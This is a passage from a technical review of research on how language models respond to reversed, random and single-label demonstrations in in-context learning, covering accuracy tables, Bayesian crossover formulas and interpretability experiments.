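| LLaMA-3.1-8B (pretrained only) | 91.9% | 37.4% | 62.6% | 65% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 47.9% | 48% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 43% |
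| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8% | 60.9% | 39.1% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 93.1% | 63.0% | 37.0% | 35% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 84.2% | 66.9% | 33.1% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 90.7% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 11% |

These results show that the models can respond to reversed labels. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 45 points of accuracy, so at least about 45% of its answers must have changed. But its score is close to 50%, which could mean either that it followed the reversed rule on half of the reviews or that it answered at random.

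The result is clearer for the pretrained version of the same model, which matched the reversed labels 62.6% of the time, a rate that is hard to explain by guessing. It also followed them more closely than the instruction-tuned version, as the comparison of PaLM with Flan-PaLM would suggest. Gemma-3-4B-IT, at the other end of the table, changed almost none of its answers. It followed the reversed labels less than both the smaller and the larger Gemma, so size alone doesn't explain the order.

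Krishna Kumar describes the answers after reversal as incoherent, matching neither the original labels nor the reversed ones. This can happen in tasks with three or four labels, but not on SST-2, which has only two. Krishna Kumar excluded unrecognisable answers, so every remaining SST-2 answer matches either the original label or the reversed one.

The paper's other argument is that demonstrations only refine the prior. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the same answer with eight correct demonstrations as with none on 89.8% of the SST-2 reviews. It was right 90.4% of the time without demonstrations and 92.5% with them. Two unrelated classifiers with those accuracies would agree on about 84% of the reviews because both are usually right. The observed agreement is only a little higher, so it is weak evidence that one set of answers was built on the other.

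#### When the prior is weak

On the hate-speech dataset, four of the models scored below 50% with no demonstrations, so they had no useful prior for that task. Three of them did well with eight correct demonstrations and then fell far below 50% with eight reversed ones:

| Model, hate speech | No demonstrations | Eight correct | Eight reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (pretrained only) | 40.5% | 75.2% | 34.6% |
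| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.3% | 78.1% | 36.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 30.2% | 73.0% | 35.9% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 41.0% | 68.4% | 59.4% |

Gemma-3-1B-IT, the smallest model that Krishna Kumar tested, switched an estimated 81% of its answers, nearly as high a share as text-davinci-002. On film reviews, it switched only about 25%. Part of the difference could come from a tendency to answer "hate" or "not hate", which reversed demonstrations might also alter. Even so, the result contradicts the general claim that models of this size cannot follow reversed labels.

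However, a model with a weak prior doesn't always follow reversed labels. LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct mostly didn't. On the Quora question pairs described earlier, reversed demonstrations made LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct more accurate.

#### An instruction on the side of the prior

Krishna Kumar's prompts began by telling the model that it was a sentiment classifier and asking it to label the review "POS" or "NEG". This instruction stayed the same when the labels in the examples were reversed, so it conflicted with them. A model that kept labeling praise as positive may have been relying on pretraining, but it was also following the instruction.

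Wei and colleagues gave no such instruction, but found that a much smaller hint can matter. When they changed "Input" and "Output" to words that revealed the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment", the smallest Codex model became worse at learning the labels "foo" and "bar" on all three datasets they tried, while the largest was almost unaffected. Krishna Kumar's small models faced a harder test because their prompts included an explicit instruction against the reversed labels and at most eight demonstrations in favour of them, compared with Wei and colleagues' 32.

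The results for the longer IMDb reviews need more caution. Krishna Kumar limited prompts to 2,048 tokens and cut any excess from the beginning, where the instruction and first demonstrations are. Eight full-length reviews could easily exceed the limit. This may be why Mistral's accuracy with correct labels fell from 90.9% with four demonstrations to 76.0% with eight. Some prompts with eight reversed demonstrations may also have lost their instruction, so Mistral's 37.0% accuracy in that condition may not be strong evidence that it followed the reversed labels.

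### Reversed labels in models with about a billion weights

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, published a month before Krishna Kumar's paper, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that even models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights can learn reversed labels. Three of the seven models it tests are transformers, the usual design, which use attention to draw on earlier text. Mamba and Mamba2 are state-space models, which instead update a compact summary as they process text. Hymba and Zamba2 combine the two designs.

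The researchers tested them on 16 tasks with up to 32 demonstrations and took the most probable of the permitted labels as the answer. In the label-flipping experiment they reversed the answer key too, so a higher score means that the model followed the reversed labels more closely. In a separate experiment, they made every demonstration label wrong but kept the original key. The scores are macro-F1:

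| Model | Original key, no demonstrations | Original key, 32 correct | Original key, 32 wrong | Reversed key, no demonstrations | Reversed key, 32 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.8 | 49.3 | 29.0 | 37.7 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.7 | 38.8 | 23.9 | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 28.7 | 37.4 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 44.8 |
| Hymba-1.5B | 32.9 | 39.8 | 23.5 | 34.6 | 42.9 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 34.5 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 34.4 | 41.6 |
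| Mamba-1.4B | 34.6 | 36.6 | 23.8 | 35.2 | 42.6 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 34.1 | 34.9 | 23.8 | 35.8 | 41.3 |

Every model's score against the reversed key rose by 5.5 to 9.2 points with reversed demonstrations. The labels affected scores against the original key, which were 11 to 20 points lower with 32 wrong labels than with 32 correct ones (second and third columns).

It is much less clear that the models overrode a prior. With no demonstrations, six of the seven already matched the reversed labels slightly better, on average, than the original ones. Their scores of 28 to 35 against the original labels are also close to 33, the macro-F1 a model gets on a balanced two-label task by giving the same answer to every item. Some of the improvement with reversed demonstrations could therefore come from learning to use more than one label.

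This difference in priors probably explains much of the disagreement with Krishna Kumar. Most of Krishna Kumar's models classified film reviews very well without any demonstrations, so they had a strong prior against the reversed labels. The other study did not test SST-2. Its 16 tasks included financial news, the sentiment of lines of poetry and several hate-speech datasets, and its small models could barely do these tasks without demonstrations.

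The number of demonstrations explains some of the rest. Krishna Kumar used at most eight reversed demonstrations. With eight, Llama-3.2-1B had gained 2.9 of its eventual 8 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B had gained nothing, but Hymba had already gained 7.1 of its 8.3 points.

The two studies also disagree less than their descriptions suggest. Both found that reversed labels changed many, but not all, of small models' answers. However, one counts a modest rise in macro-F1 as learning the reversed task, while the other counts anything short of a logically impossible score as failure.

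*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) separates the two influences more directly. For each query, the researchers measured how strongly the model preferred one label over the other, as a difference in log-probability, with ordinary demonstrations and again with reversed ones. In the ordinary prompt, the demonstrations and the meanings of the label words push the same way, and in the reversed prompt they push in opposite ways. If R is the push from the demonstrations and P is the push from the word meanings, then

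preference in the ordinary prompt = R + P

preference in the reversed prompt = R − P

R is half the sum of the two preferences, and P is half their difference. Across four model sizes, P/R fell from 1.03 in the smallest model (well under a billion weights) to 0.73 in the largest (8 billion). The two influences were almost exactly balanced in the smallest model. The largest preferred the reversed label by 1.05 in natural log-probability, or odds of nearly three to one.

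These figures also imply that the influence of word meanings grew with model size, though the influence of the demonstrations grew more. R rose from roughly 1 in the smallest model to about 3.9 in the largest, while P rose from roughly 1 to about 2.8. Wei and colleagues had proposed that larger models follow reversed labels despite having stronger priors, and the same pattern appears here in far smaller models than theirs.

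### Telling the model that the labels are reversed

An instruction can also match the reversed labels. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) reversed the answers in Navigate, a task in which the model must decide whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a combined method that fine-tunes the model on prompts containing demonstrations.

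They then warned the model in every training and test prompt that "yes" and "no" had swapped places and that it should give the opposite of the answer it thought was right. The warning substantially improved the results of both methods. It makes the prior easy to use, since the model can solve the problem as usual and then reverse its answer. Without the warning, the model has to infer from the examples that it should reverse its answers.

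This result concerns models whose weights changed during training, so it isn't direct evidence about in-context learning. Fine-tuning generally makes better use of many examples than prompting does. On 23 tasks from the same collection, with ordinary labels and about 150 examples for most tasks, Google's Gemma-2 9B averaged 56.6% with demonstrations alone, 69.7% with fine-tuning and 78.7% with the combined method. A model that doesn't follow reversed labels in a prompt might therefore still learn them through fine-tuning.

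Current reasoning models might not need a warning that the labels are reversed. A model that reasons in writing before it answers could notice that every label in its prompt is the opposite of the expected one, and then either adopt the new rule or treat the labels as mistakes. Its answer would depend on what it infers the user wants, as well as on its prior and the demonstrations.

None of these reversal experiments tested a frontier or reasoning model from 2026. The peptide study by Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone used current models and wrong labels, but its labels described measured properties of molecules, and models probably have much weaker priors about those than about praise and complaint. The 2023 results are therefore a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would respond to reversed sentiment labels.

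### Reversing the text instead of the label

Contrastive demonstrations pair an original review with a version rewritten to have the opposite sentiment, each with its correct label:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast | positive |
| A cold, unfunny film with a dreadful cast | negative |

The two texts share their subject, length and structure, so the pair isolates the words that determine the label. A model could not tell the texts apart by an incidental feature such as length. An experimenter would still have to reverse the labels on both texts to find out whether the model was using its prior or the demonstrations.

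Language models can now do the rewriting that once required crowd workers. *iFlip* (2026) tests a method that improves such rewrites over several rounds of feedback. The tests use models with 7 to 70 billion weights and cover IMDb reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences. The paper compares the method with earlier ones, including one that finds the 25% of words that matter most to a classification and includes them in the rewriting model's prompt.

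When a model rewrites reviews to reverse their sentiment, it may fail on some of them. If the experimenter changes the labels of those reviews anyway, the labels will be false, and a set of contrastive demonstrations will accidentally include some with reversed labels.

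## How the number of demonstrations changes the result

Reversed labels can look harmless or very damaging, depending on how many the prompt contains. In Krishna Kumar's sentiment tasks, one reversed demonstration lowered the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct by 5 to 10 percentage points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. A test with only one would have suggested that demonstrations have little effect on the model's answers.

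It is also hard to know in advance how many demonstrations are enough. When *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* varied the share of correct labels, scores mostly levelled off after eight demonstrations. But with fully reversed labels, most of the improvement for some of the same models came between eight and 32 demonstrations, so eight would have been too few for the reversal test.

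### A prediction after every demonstration

Kossen and colleagues measured predictions at every number of demonstrations in a prompt, so they didn't have to choose one. A language model computes probabilities for the next token at every position in a prompt, using only the text up to that point. Researchers usually use only the last prediction, which is for the query. But if a prompt contains 60 labelled reviews, the prediction just before the eleventh label is a ten-shot prediction for the eleventh review. The model's probabilities at all 60 labels therefore give the whole curve, from zero-shot to 59-shot, in one run.

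They rescaled the probabilities so that the permitted labels added up to 100%, and averaged the results over 500 random selections of demonstrations (100 when they replaced the labels). They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on nine tasks, including SST-2. The length of text a model could accept limited the number of demonstrations. LLaMA-2 had room for 140 of the short SST-2 reviews but only 28 of the longer items in RTE.

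Besides accuracy, they recorded two measures of confidence. Log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Entropy measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the labels, whether or not it is right:

entropy = −(sum over labels of p × ln p)

Suppose a review is positive, and a model's probability for "positive" is 95% in one prompt and 55% in another:

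| Probability of "positive" | Answer | Log likelihood | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | positive | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 55% | positive | −0.60 | 0.69 |

Accuracy is the same in both rows, but the second model is close to guessing (with two labels, the maximum entropy is ln 2, or 0.693). When Kossen and colleagues added demonstrations with ordinary labels on SST-2, accuracy soon stopped rising, but log likelihood kept improving.

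### Random labels do more harm in longer prompts

As the prompt grew, log likelihood with random labels eventually fell further and further behind log likelihood with correct labels. With the maximum number of SST-2 demonstrations, LLaMA-2 70B's accuracy was 35 points lower with random labels than with correct ones. Its log likelihood was 0.51 lower, so the probability it gave the correct label was typically about 1.7 times as high with correct demonstrations as with random ones. Falcon 7B's accuracy was only 7 points lower with random labels, but its log likelihood was still 0.20 lower. LLaMA-2 70B did worse with random labels on all nine tasks.

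Accuracy was also less sensitive than log likelihood to partly random labels. When Kossen and colleagues randomized a growing share of the SST-2 labels, the log likelihood of LLaMA-2 70B dropped when 20% were random, but its accuracy stayed fairly constant until the share reached 60%. Even then, about 70% of the labels would still have been correct, because a random label is right about half the time.

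These results conflict with the claim by Min and colleagues that random labels barely matter. Kossen and colleagues offer four reasons for the difference:

- Min and colleagues did not measure confidence, which is more sensitive to random labels than accuracy is.
- They used 16 demonstrations, and the damage grows with the number.
- Only one of their models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more.
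- On some tasks their models may have been close to guessing, which leaves wrong labels little accuracy to destroy.

Min and colleagues did try numbers of demonstrations other than 16, but for classification they did so only with MetaICL. Their flat curve may therefore reflect how that model behaves more than how longer prompts affect models in general.

### A task that pretraining could not have covered

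A drop in confidence shows that a model uses the labels, but not that it can learn a link between inputs and labels that it has never seen. To test whether a model can do this, Kossen and colleagues had it identify who wrote each of a set of private messages that two of them had sent each other on Slack, a workplace chat service. After they removed items such as bare links and meeting notes, 58 messages by one author and 51 by the other remained, with a median length of 68 characters. One message read "Would 10.30am on Tuesday work?"

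A model that always named the more frequent author would be right about 53% of the time. Every model except Falcon-7B-Instruct did better than guessing, and LLaMA-2 models improved with size and with more demonstrations. Pretraining may teach a model that people differ in style, but not how each of these two authors writes.

Some messages greet the other author by name, so a model could rule that person out as the writer without learning anything about style. But accuracy was very similar when the researchers swapped the two names in all the labels, which would have made this clue misleading. Most of the success therefore probably came from the demonstrations.

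### Reversed labels leave models less certain

Kossen and colleagues then reversed both the labels and the answer key on the standard tasks. In the large models they highlight, accuracy against the reversed key rose well above chance, so the models could learn a rule that contradicted their pretraining. But the models' confidence stayed lower than with ordinary labels, and more demonstrations did not seem to close the gap.

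Here are the differences between ordinary and reversed labels on SST-2, each at the largest number of demonstrations that fitted:

| Model | Demonstrations | Accuracy lost (points) | Entropy gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 140 | 34 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 140 | 14 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 140 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Falcon 7B | 67 | 49 | 0.28 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 67 | 63 | 0.37 |
| Falcon 40B | 67 | 15 | 0.39 |
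| Falcon 40B Instruct | 67 | 29 | 0.48 |

LLaMA-2 70B's loss of accuracy is too small to distinguish from chance, but both measures of confidence show that pretraining still had an effect. Its log likelihood was 0.08 lower with reversed labels, and its entropy was 0.17 higher. If the model was almost certain with ordinary labels, that extra entropy corresponds to being about 96% sure of each answer with reversed ones. By contrast, Falcon 7B Instruct lost 63 points of accuracy, so it matched the reversed labels on at most 37% of the reviews and mostly kept its usual answers, even after 67 demonstrations with reversed labels. Both instruction-tuned Falcon models lost more accuracy than the versions without instruction tuning, as expected from the earlier comparison of PaLM with Flan-PaLM.

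The models learned labels with no usual meaning ("A" for negative and "B" for positive) more slowly than the ordinary labels but faster than the reversed ones. They learned the opposite assignment, "A" for positive and "B" for negative, about as easily.

Kossen and colleagues also tried telling the models that the labels were reversed, for example by stating that negative meant positive and positive meant negative. On SST-2, this helped LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B when there were few demonstrations, but not in long prompts. It had surprisingly little effect on LLaMA-2 70B.

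Even an exact copy of the query among the demonstrations did not guarantee the right answer. In prompts with ten SST-2 demonstrations, including a copy improved performance with reversed labels, but the models still did better with ordinary labels. A model that copied the label from the matching demonstration would have been right every time with either set of labels.

### Recent demonstrations count for more

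Two prompts with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed demonstrations can produce different answers if the order differs. Kossen and colleagues compared three arrangements: ordinary labels followed by reversed ones, reversed labels followed by ordinary ones, and the two alternating. The models leaned towards whichever rule came last, whereas a learner that weighted all its evidence equally would make the same predictions in all three cases.

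The order of the demonstrations complicates any experiment that reverses only some of the labels. If most of the reversed demonstrations are near the query, the model may follow them even when they are a minority. For LLaMA-2 70B on a hate-speech task, the order made little difference when the rule changed after 10 or 20 demonstrations, but a clear difference when it changed after 30. An experiment with short prompts can therefore miss this effect.

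### A formula for the crossover

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for the number of demonstrations at which a model switches from its prior to the rule in the prompt. They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, that the labels have their usual meanings or that they follow the demonstrated rule. Bayes' rule, written with logarithms, turns this into a sum:

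log odds of following the demonstrations = log prior odds + log evidence from the demonstrations

Log odds of 0 mean the two hypotheses are equally likely, and log odds of 2 mean odds of e², or about 7 to 1, in favour of the demonstrated rule. The log prior odds, b, are negative when pretraining favours the usual meanings.

If each reversed demonstration added the same amount of evidence, the total would grow in proportion to their number, N. Earlier studies of long prompts had found diminishing returns, so Bigelow and colleagues let the n-th demonstration add A × n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. When α is 0.3, the tenth demonstration adds half as much as the first and the hundredth adds a quarter as much. Summing over all N demonstrations gives approximately

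A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

where γ stands for A/(1 − α). The full formula is then

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

At the crossover, N*, the log odds are 0:

γN*^(1−α) = −b

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values b = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.3, the crossover N* is 5^(1/0.7), or about 10 demonstrations. With a stronger prior, b = −6, it rises to 7.5^(1/0.7), or about 18. The prior is 1.5 times as strong, but the model needs about 1.8 times as many demonstrations because each new one adds less than the one before.

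The log odds convert to a probability through 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), which produces an S-shaped curve:

| Demonstrations | Probability of following them, b = −4 | Probability of following them, b = −6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 13% | 2% |
| 8 | 36% | 7% |
| 16 | 83% | 39% |
| 32 | 99% | 95% |

These two imaginary models differ only in b. A researcher who tested them with four demonstrations would say that both rely on pretraining. With 16, the researcher would say that they are fundamentally different, and with 32, that both rely on the demonstrations.

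#### The test on reversed sentiment

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on sentences from financial news, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They rotated the labels instead of swapping two, because there were three (positive, neutral and negative), and measured the probability the model gave to the rotated label. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.96. The model needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt the rotated labels than to adopt the personality traits in the paper's other tasks.

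That correlation covers changes in both the number of demonstrations and the strength of activation steering, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to a model's internal state to push it towards a behaviour. The experimenters tested the formula by predicting results they had held back for some steering strengths. They did not fit it to short prompts and then predict results for long ones, which would have been a harder test of the N^(1−α) term.

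A close fit also does not prove that a model is doing anything like Bayesian inference. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared their own Bayesian curve with three others, using small models trained on artificial data. The average errors were almost the same, from 0.027 to 0.028. The Bayesian curve did better when they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the data and predicted the rest, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the next-best curve.

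The diminishing returns may depend on the demonstrations as well as on the model. In a controlled experiment, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) found that evidence grew in proportion to the number of demonstrations, which corresponds to α = 0. Each demonstration was drawn independently and carried a known average amount of information about the task. Reversed film reviews probably overlap more, since a fourth repeats much of what the first three showed. With b = −4, γ = 0.8 and no diminishing returns, the crossover would come at five demonstrations instead of ten.

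The crossover also varies between datasets for the same model. On SST-2, a set of film reviews with two labels, Krishna Kumar found that about half of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the reversed labels after eight demonstrations. If that reflects a crossover rather than guessing, the model switches much sooner on SST-2 than on financial news with three labels.

### A lasting plateau, or a prior that enough evidence outweighs?

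Kossen and colleagues concluded that no number of demonstrations can remove the effect of label meanings learned in pretraining. The formula from Bigelow and colleagues implies instead that enough demonstrations will outweigh any prior, because the prior term, b, is fixed while the evidence grows without limit.

The two conclusions are partly compatible because they concern different measurements. A model can switch nearly all its answers while remaining less confident than usual, as LLaMA-2 70B did on SST-2. The term b also stays in the formula as demonstrations are added. If ordinary and reversed demonstrations carry equal evidence, the log odds of the demonstrated label are −b + γN^(1−α) with ordinary labels and b + γN^(1−α) with reversed ones. With b = −4, these differ by 8 for any number of demonstrations.

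The gap in probability, however, should shrink towards zero. With b = −4 and 32 demonstrations, the formula gives over 99% for the reversed label and almost exactly 100% for the ordinary one, and the entropies are nearly equal. This prediction conflicts with the results of Kossen and colleagues, who still found a difference in entropy at the longest prompts they could use.

If α is 0.8, doubling the number of demonstrations raises the evidence by only 15%. On a graph that stops at 67 or 140 demonstrations, growth this slow could easily look like a plateau.

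The curve could also be truly flat for a reason other than a lasting prior. Arora and colleagues model the curve with one parameter for how likely a task seemed at the start and another for how well the model predicts examples once it has identified the task. As demonstrations accumulate, the model's confidence approaches the level set by the second parameter, not 100%. If a model can apply a reversed rule with only 90% confidence, its curve will level off at 90% even when it has fully identified the reversal.

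The most direct way to help decide between these explanations is to extend the curve to hundreds or thousands of demonstrations and plot log odds. The context windows of 2023 models were too short for this, but those of many current models are long enough. Accuracy and probability both flatten as they approach 100%, so they can hide continued growth. If the log odds keep rising, the demonstrations are slowly outweighing the prior. If they stop rising well below the level reached with ordinary labels, something is limiting them.

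A formula with an explicit ceiling would measure that level separately from the crossover. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses one for a task in which a model reads a walk through an arbitrary network of words and has to predict a permitted next step:

probability = p₀ + (q − p₀) × S(b + γN^(1−α))

S is the S-shaped function from before, p₀ is the success rate in short prompts and q is the ceiling. Researchers could fit q for ordinary, reversed and abstract labels in the same model. Like reversed labels, abstract labels require the model to learn an unfamiliar pairing, but they have no usual meaning to overcome. If only the reversed labels had a low ceiling, their usual meanings would be the likely cause. If reversed and abstract labels had equally low ceilings, the more likely cause would be that the model has trouble applying any new labelling rule.

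When Kossen and colleagues swapped the two authors' names as labels for the private messages, confidence changed much less than on most of the standard tasks. This suggests that the gap on the standard tasks comes largely from pretraining, not from a general difficulty with swapped labels. It doesn't show whether the gap would last in a much longer prompt.

In late 2025, Bornschein and colleagues found that demonstrations alone still worked very badly with reversed answers on Navigate, the task about returning to a starting point. The poor result at the lengths they tried would fit either a lasting plateau or a crossover at greater lengths.

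### Why agreement rises in one test and falls in the other

Zheng and colleagues found that adding demonstrations made answers more stable when they shuffled the words in the query, but less stable when they reversed the sentiments in the demonstrations. Both trends can occur if demonstrations influence the answer more as their number grows.

To see how, take a positive review and the same invented values as before, so that pretraining contributes 4 to the log odds of "positive" and N demonstrations contribute 0.8 × N^0.7. Ordinary demonstrations add to the prior and reversed ones subtract from it. Assume also that shuffling the words makes the review harder to read and takes 5 off the total. The log odds of "positive" are then:

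| Prompt | 1 demonstration | 12 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| Query shuffled | −0.2 | 3.6 |
| Labels reversed | 3.2 | −0.6 |

With one demonstration, shuffling changes the answer to "negative" and reversal has no effect, but with twelve, only reversal changes the answer. Real reviews differ in how strongly pretraining favours one label, so their answers would switch at different numbers of demonstrations, and average agreement would rise or fall gradually.

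Another good explanation for the rise under shuffling is that more demonstrations teach a model how to answer. If a small model with a single demonstration gives no recognisable label, or nearly always the same one, its answers before and after shuffling are unlikely to agree more often than chance. After twelve demonstrations it has learned what an answer looks like, so the scores can reflect its underlying judgement of the reviews.

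Gemma-2 2B had the sharpest rise, and this explanation is very plausible for that model. With one demonstration and no written reasoning, it got only 24% of the implicit laptop reviews right, which is worse than guessing even among three labels. Adding reasoning to the demonstration raised this to 62%. The shuffling test seems to have used prompts with reasoning, so the 24% score is only indirect evidence about that test, but it shows how badly the model could fail with a single demonstration.

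In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much demonstrations help by showing a model which labels are allowed and how to word them. They gave four instruction-tuned models, including GPT-3.5, five demonstrations for each of nine classification tasks, and sorted the answers into three groups. Some answers were outside the label set, such as "neutral" when only positive and negative were allowed. Others had the right meaning but unexpected wording, such as "no-entailment" for "not entailment". The rest used an allowed label in the expected wording.

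Much of the improvement over zero-shot came from turning unusable answers into usable ones. Among answers that were usable both with and without demonstrations, the demonstrations corrected many wrong ones but made a similar number of correct ones wrong. Demonstrations with wrong labels affected the form of the answers almost as much as correctly labeled ones did.

The fall in agreement under reversal is therefore better evidence than the rise under shuffling. Reversed demonstrations teach the answer format as well as ordinary ones do, so a more consistent format should raise agreement in both tests. If agreement falls anyway, the content of the demonstrations must be lowering it by more than the format raises it. This could happen because the model has learned the reversed rule or because the contradictions have only made it less certain.

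Comparing the probabilities a model gives each label, as Kossen and colleagues did, would remove unusable answers from the shuffling test, though the model could still favour one label throughout. Another check is to repeat the test at each number of demonstrations with random labels, which show the format but no consistent link between texts and labels. If agreement under shuffling rose as steeply with random labels as with correct ones, the rise would not be evidence that the model was relying more on what the demonstrations show about sentiment.

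## Evidence from inside the model

Two models can produce identical outputs through different computations, so counting their answers cannot tell them apart. Suppose both label "A tedious film with one good scene" positive after a prompt whose demonstrations have reversed labels. The first model matched the text to similar demonstrations and copied their label, without ever forming the answer "negative". The second formed "negative" as usual, and a later step replaced it.

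The same problem arises when a model's answers are evenly split. In Krishna Kumar's tests, about half of one model's answers on film reviews matched the reversed labels. This would happen if pretraining and the examples in the prompt both had strong effects that nearly cancelled out, or if both had weak effects.

### Ways of looking inside

Most of these studies concern transformers, which process a prompt in layers. Each layer adds to the model's internal state, a long list of numbers for each token. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Demonstrations can affect the answer to the query only through attention.

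Ablation removes a head's output, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures how the answers change. Activation patching copies some of the internal numbers from a run on one prompt into a run on another, to see whether the answer moves with them. The logit lens reads a provisional answer from a middle layer by applying the model's last step early:

provisional scores = W × normalized(h)

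Here h is the internal state after that layer, and W is the table of weights that normally turns the final state into a score for every token.

The lens can show that an answer is readable at some layer, but not that the model later uses it. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) draws this distinction between what a researcher can decode from a model and what affects its behaviour. Ablation and patching change the model's computation, so they can provide causal evidence.

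### Reversed labels, layer by layer

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) used the logit lens to study the effect of consistently wrong labels, with up to 40 demonstrations from each of 14 datasets. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with wrong labels as with correct ones. The two then diverged sharply (in GPT-J, between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets), and accuracy with wrong labels fell in the layers that followed.

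Removing GPT-J's late layers therefore improved its answers to prompts with wrong labels:

| GPT-J, average accuracy | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Late layers removed | 64.0% | 47.7% |
| Only the attention heads in those layers removed | 64.5% | 47.6% |
| Only the other components in those layers removed | 65.8% | 38.0% |

The late attention heads were responsible for nearly all of this effect. Some attended to the labels of prompt examples from the same class as the query and made those labels more probable. Removing five such heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones on average, while removing five random heads barely helped. The pattern was much weaker in GPT-NeoX, where removing the late layers raised accuracy with wrong labels by less than one point.

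For GPT-J, at least, these results favour the second of the two imaginary models, which forms its usual answer and then replaces it. GPT-J may, however, use the usual answer to work out the new one. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which demonstrations such as "1 + 1 = 3" give one more than the true sum. The models did this in two steps, and the second used the result of the first. If a model handles reversed sentiment similarly, as in Li and colleagues' "cold movie" example, it needs the usual answer to reverse it, and the lens would show "negative" followed by "positive".

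### Eight demonstrations with one label

Liu looked for the same pattern in the single-label prompts mentioned earlier, such as eight demonstrations labelled "cat" followed by a description of a dog. In the six models, accuracy was at most 12% with these prompts but 51% to 86% with balanced labels. For Qwen3-8B, a single "dog" among the eight labels raised accuracy from 0% to 42%.

In layers 9 to 11 of the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for nearly 100% of the dog descriptions, even though every demonstration was labeled "cat". By layer 14, the figure was 0%.

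Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overrides it. The balanced prompts make this less certain, because their scores also reached nearly 100% in the middle layers but ended at only 49%. Liu scored only dog descriptions here, so a middle layer that favoured "dog" for every text would get a perfect score. Scoring cat descriptions the same way would show whether the layer distinguishes the two animals.

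The patching experiments provide causal evidence. For each query, Liu took the attention output at the final token from a run with balanced labels and inserted it into the run with a single label. The measure of success was

recovery = (P_patched − P_single) / (P_balanced − P_single)

where each P is the probability of "dog". In Pythia-1B, patching three layers raised that probability from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 it had with balanced labels. Liu puts the average recovery at 98.4%, with an interval from 84% to 112%. Llama needed more layers:

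| Model | Layers patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 3 of 16 | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 of 16 | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 of 16 | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 of 16 | 100% |

The result in the last row was guaranteed. The final token is the same in both prompts, and only attention can bring in anything that differs between them, so replacing all the attention output must reproduce the balanced run exactly. The Pythia result is informative because three layers were enough. Liu tried all 560 possible sets of three layers, which recovered 18% on average.

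Patching four of Pythia's 128 heads recovered 88%. Removing the heads that contributed most directly to "cat" did not restore "dog", and it also reduced performance with balanced labels. Other heads can apparently have the same effect. These experiments show where the demonstrations influence the final computation, but they don't establish that the model had selected "dog" beforehand.

All six models are small, and the texts are short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks". The basic set-up had only ten test items per class, which Liu reused with many random orderings of the demonstrations. For Pythia-1B on dogs and cats, the accuracy gap between balanced and single-label prompts is 56, 64 or 80 points, depending on the comparison. The effect is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain.

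### Is this incompatible with Bayesian inference?

The single-label result is consistent with accounts of in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which a model weighs possible tasks by how well each explains the prompt, although Liu argues that the findings contradict these accounts. "The answer is always cat" is a possible task, and Liu grants that identical labels are strong evidence for it. Suppose all eight texts are labeled "cat" but four describe dogs, and ordinary demonstrations have one wrong label in 20. The four false labels would have a probability of (1/20)⁴, or one in 160,000, under the usual rule and 1 under the constant rule.

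In a harder case, Liu labelled the eight demonstrations with a mix of the nonsense words foo, bar, vex, nit and orb, so that no single answer dominated. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should ignore these labels, because varied nonsense fits no coherent task, and return to sensible answers. Four models still gave the five words a combined probability of 42% to 67%, an average of roughly 8% to 13% per word. "Dog" got less than 0.2%.

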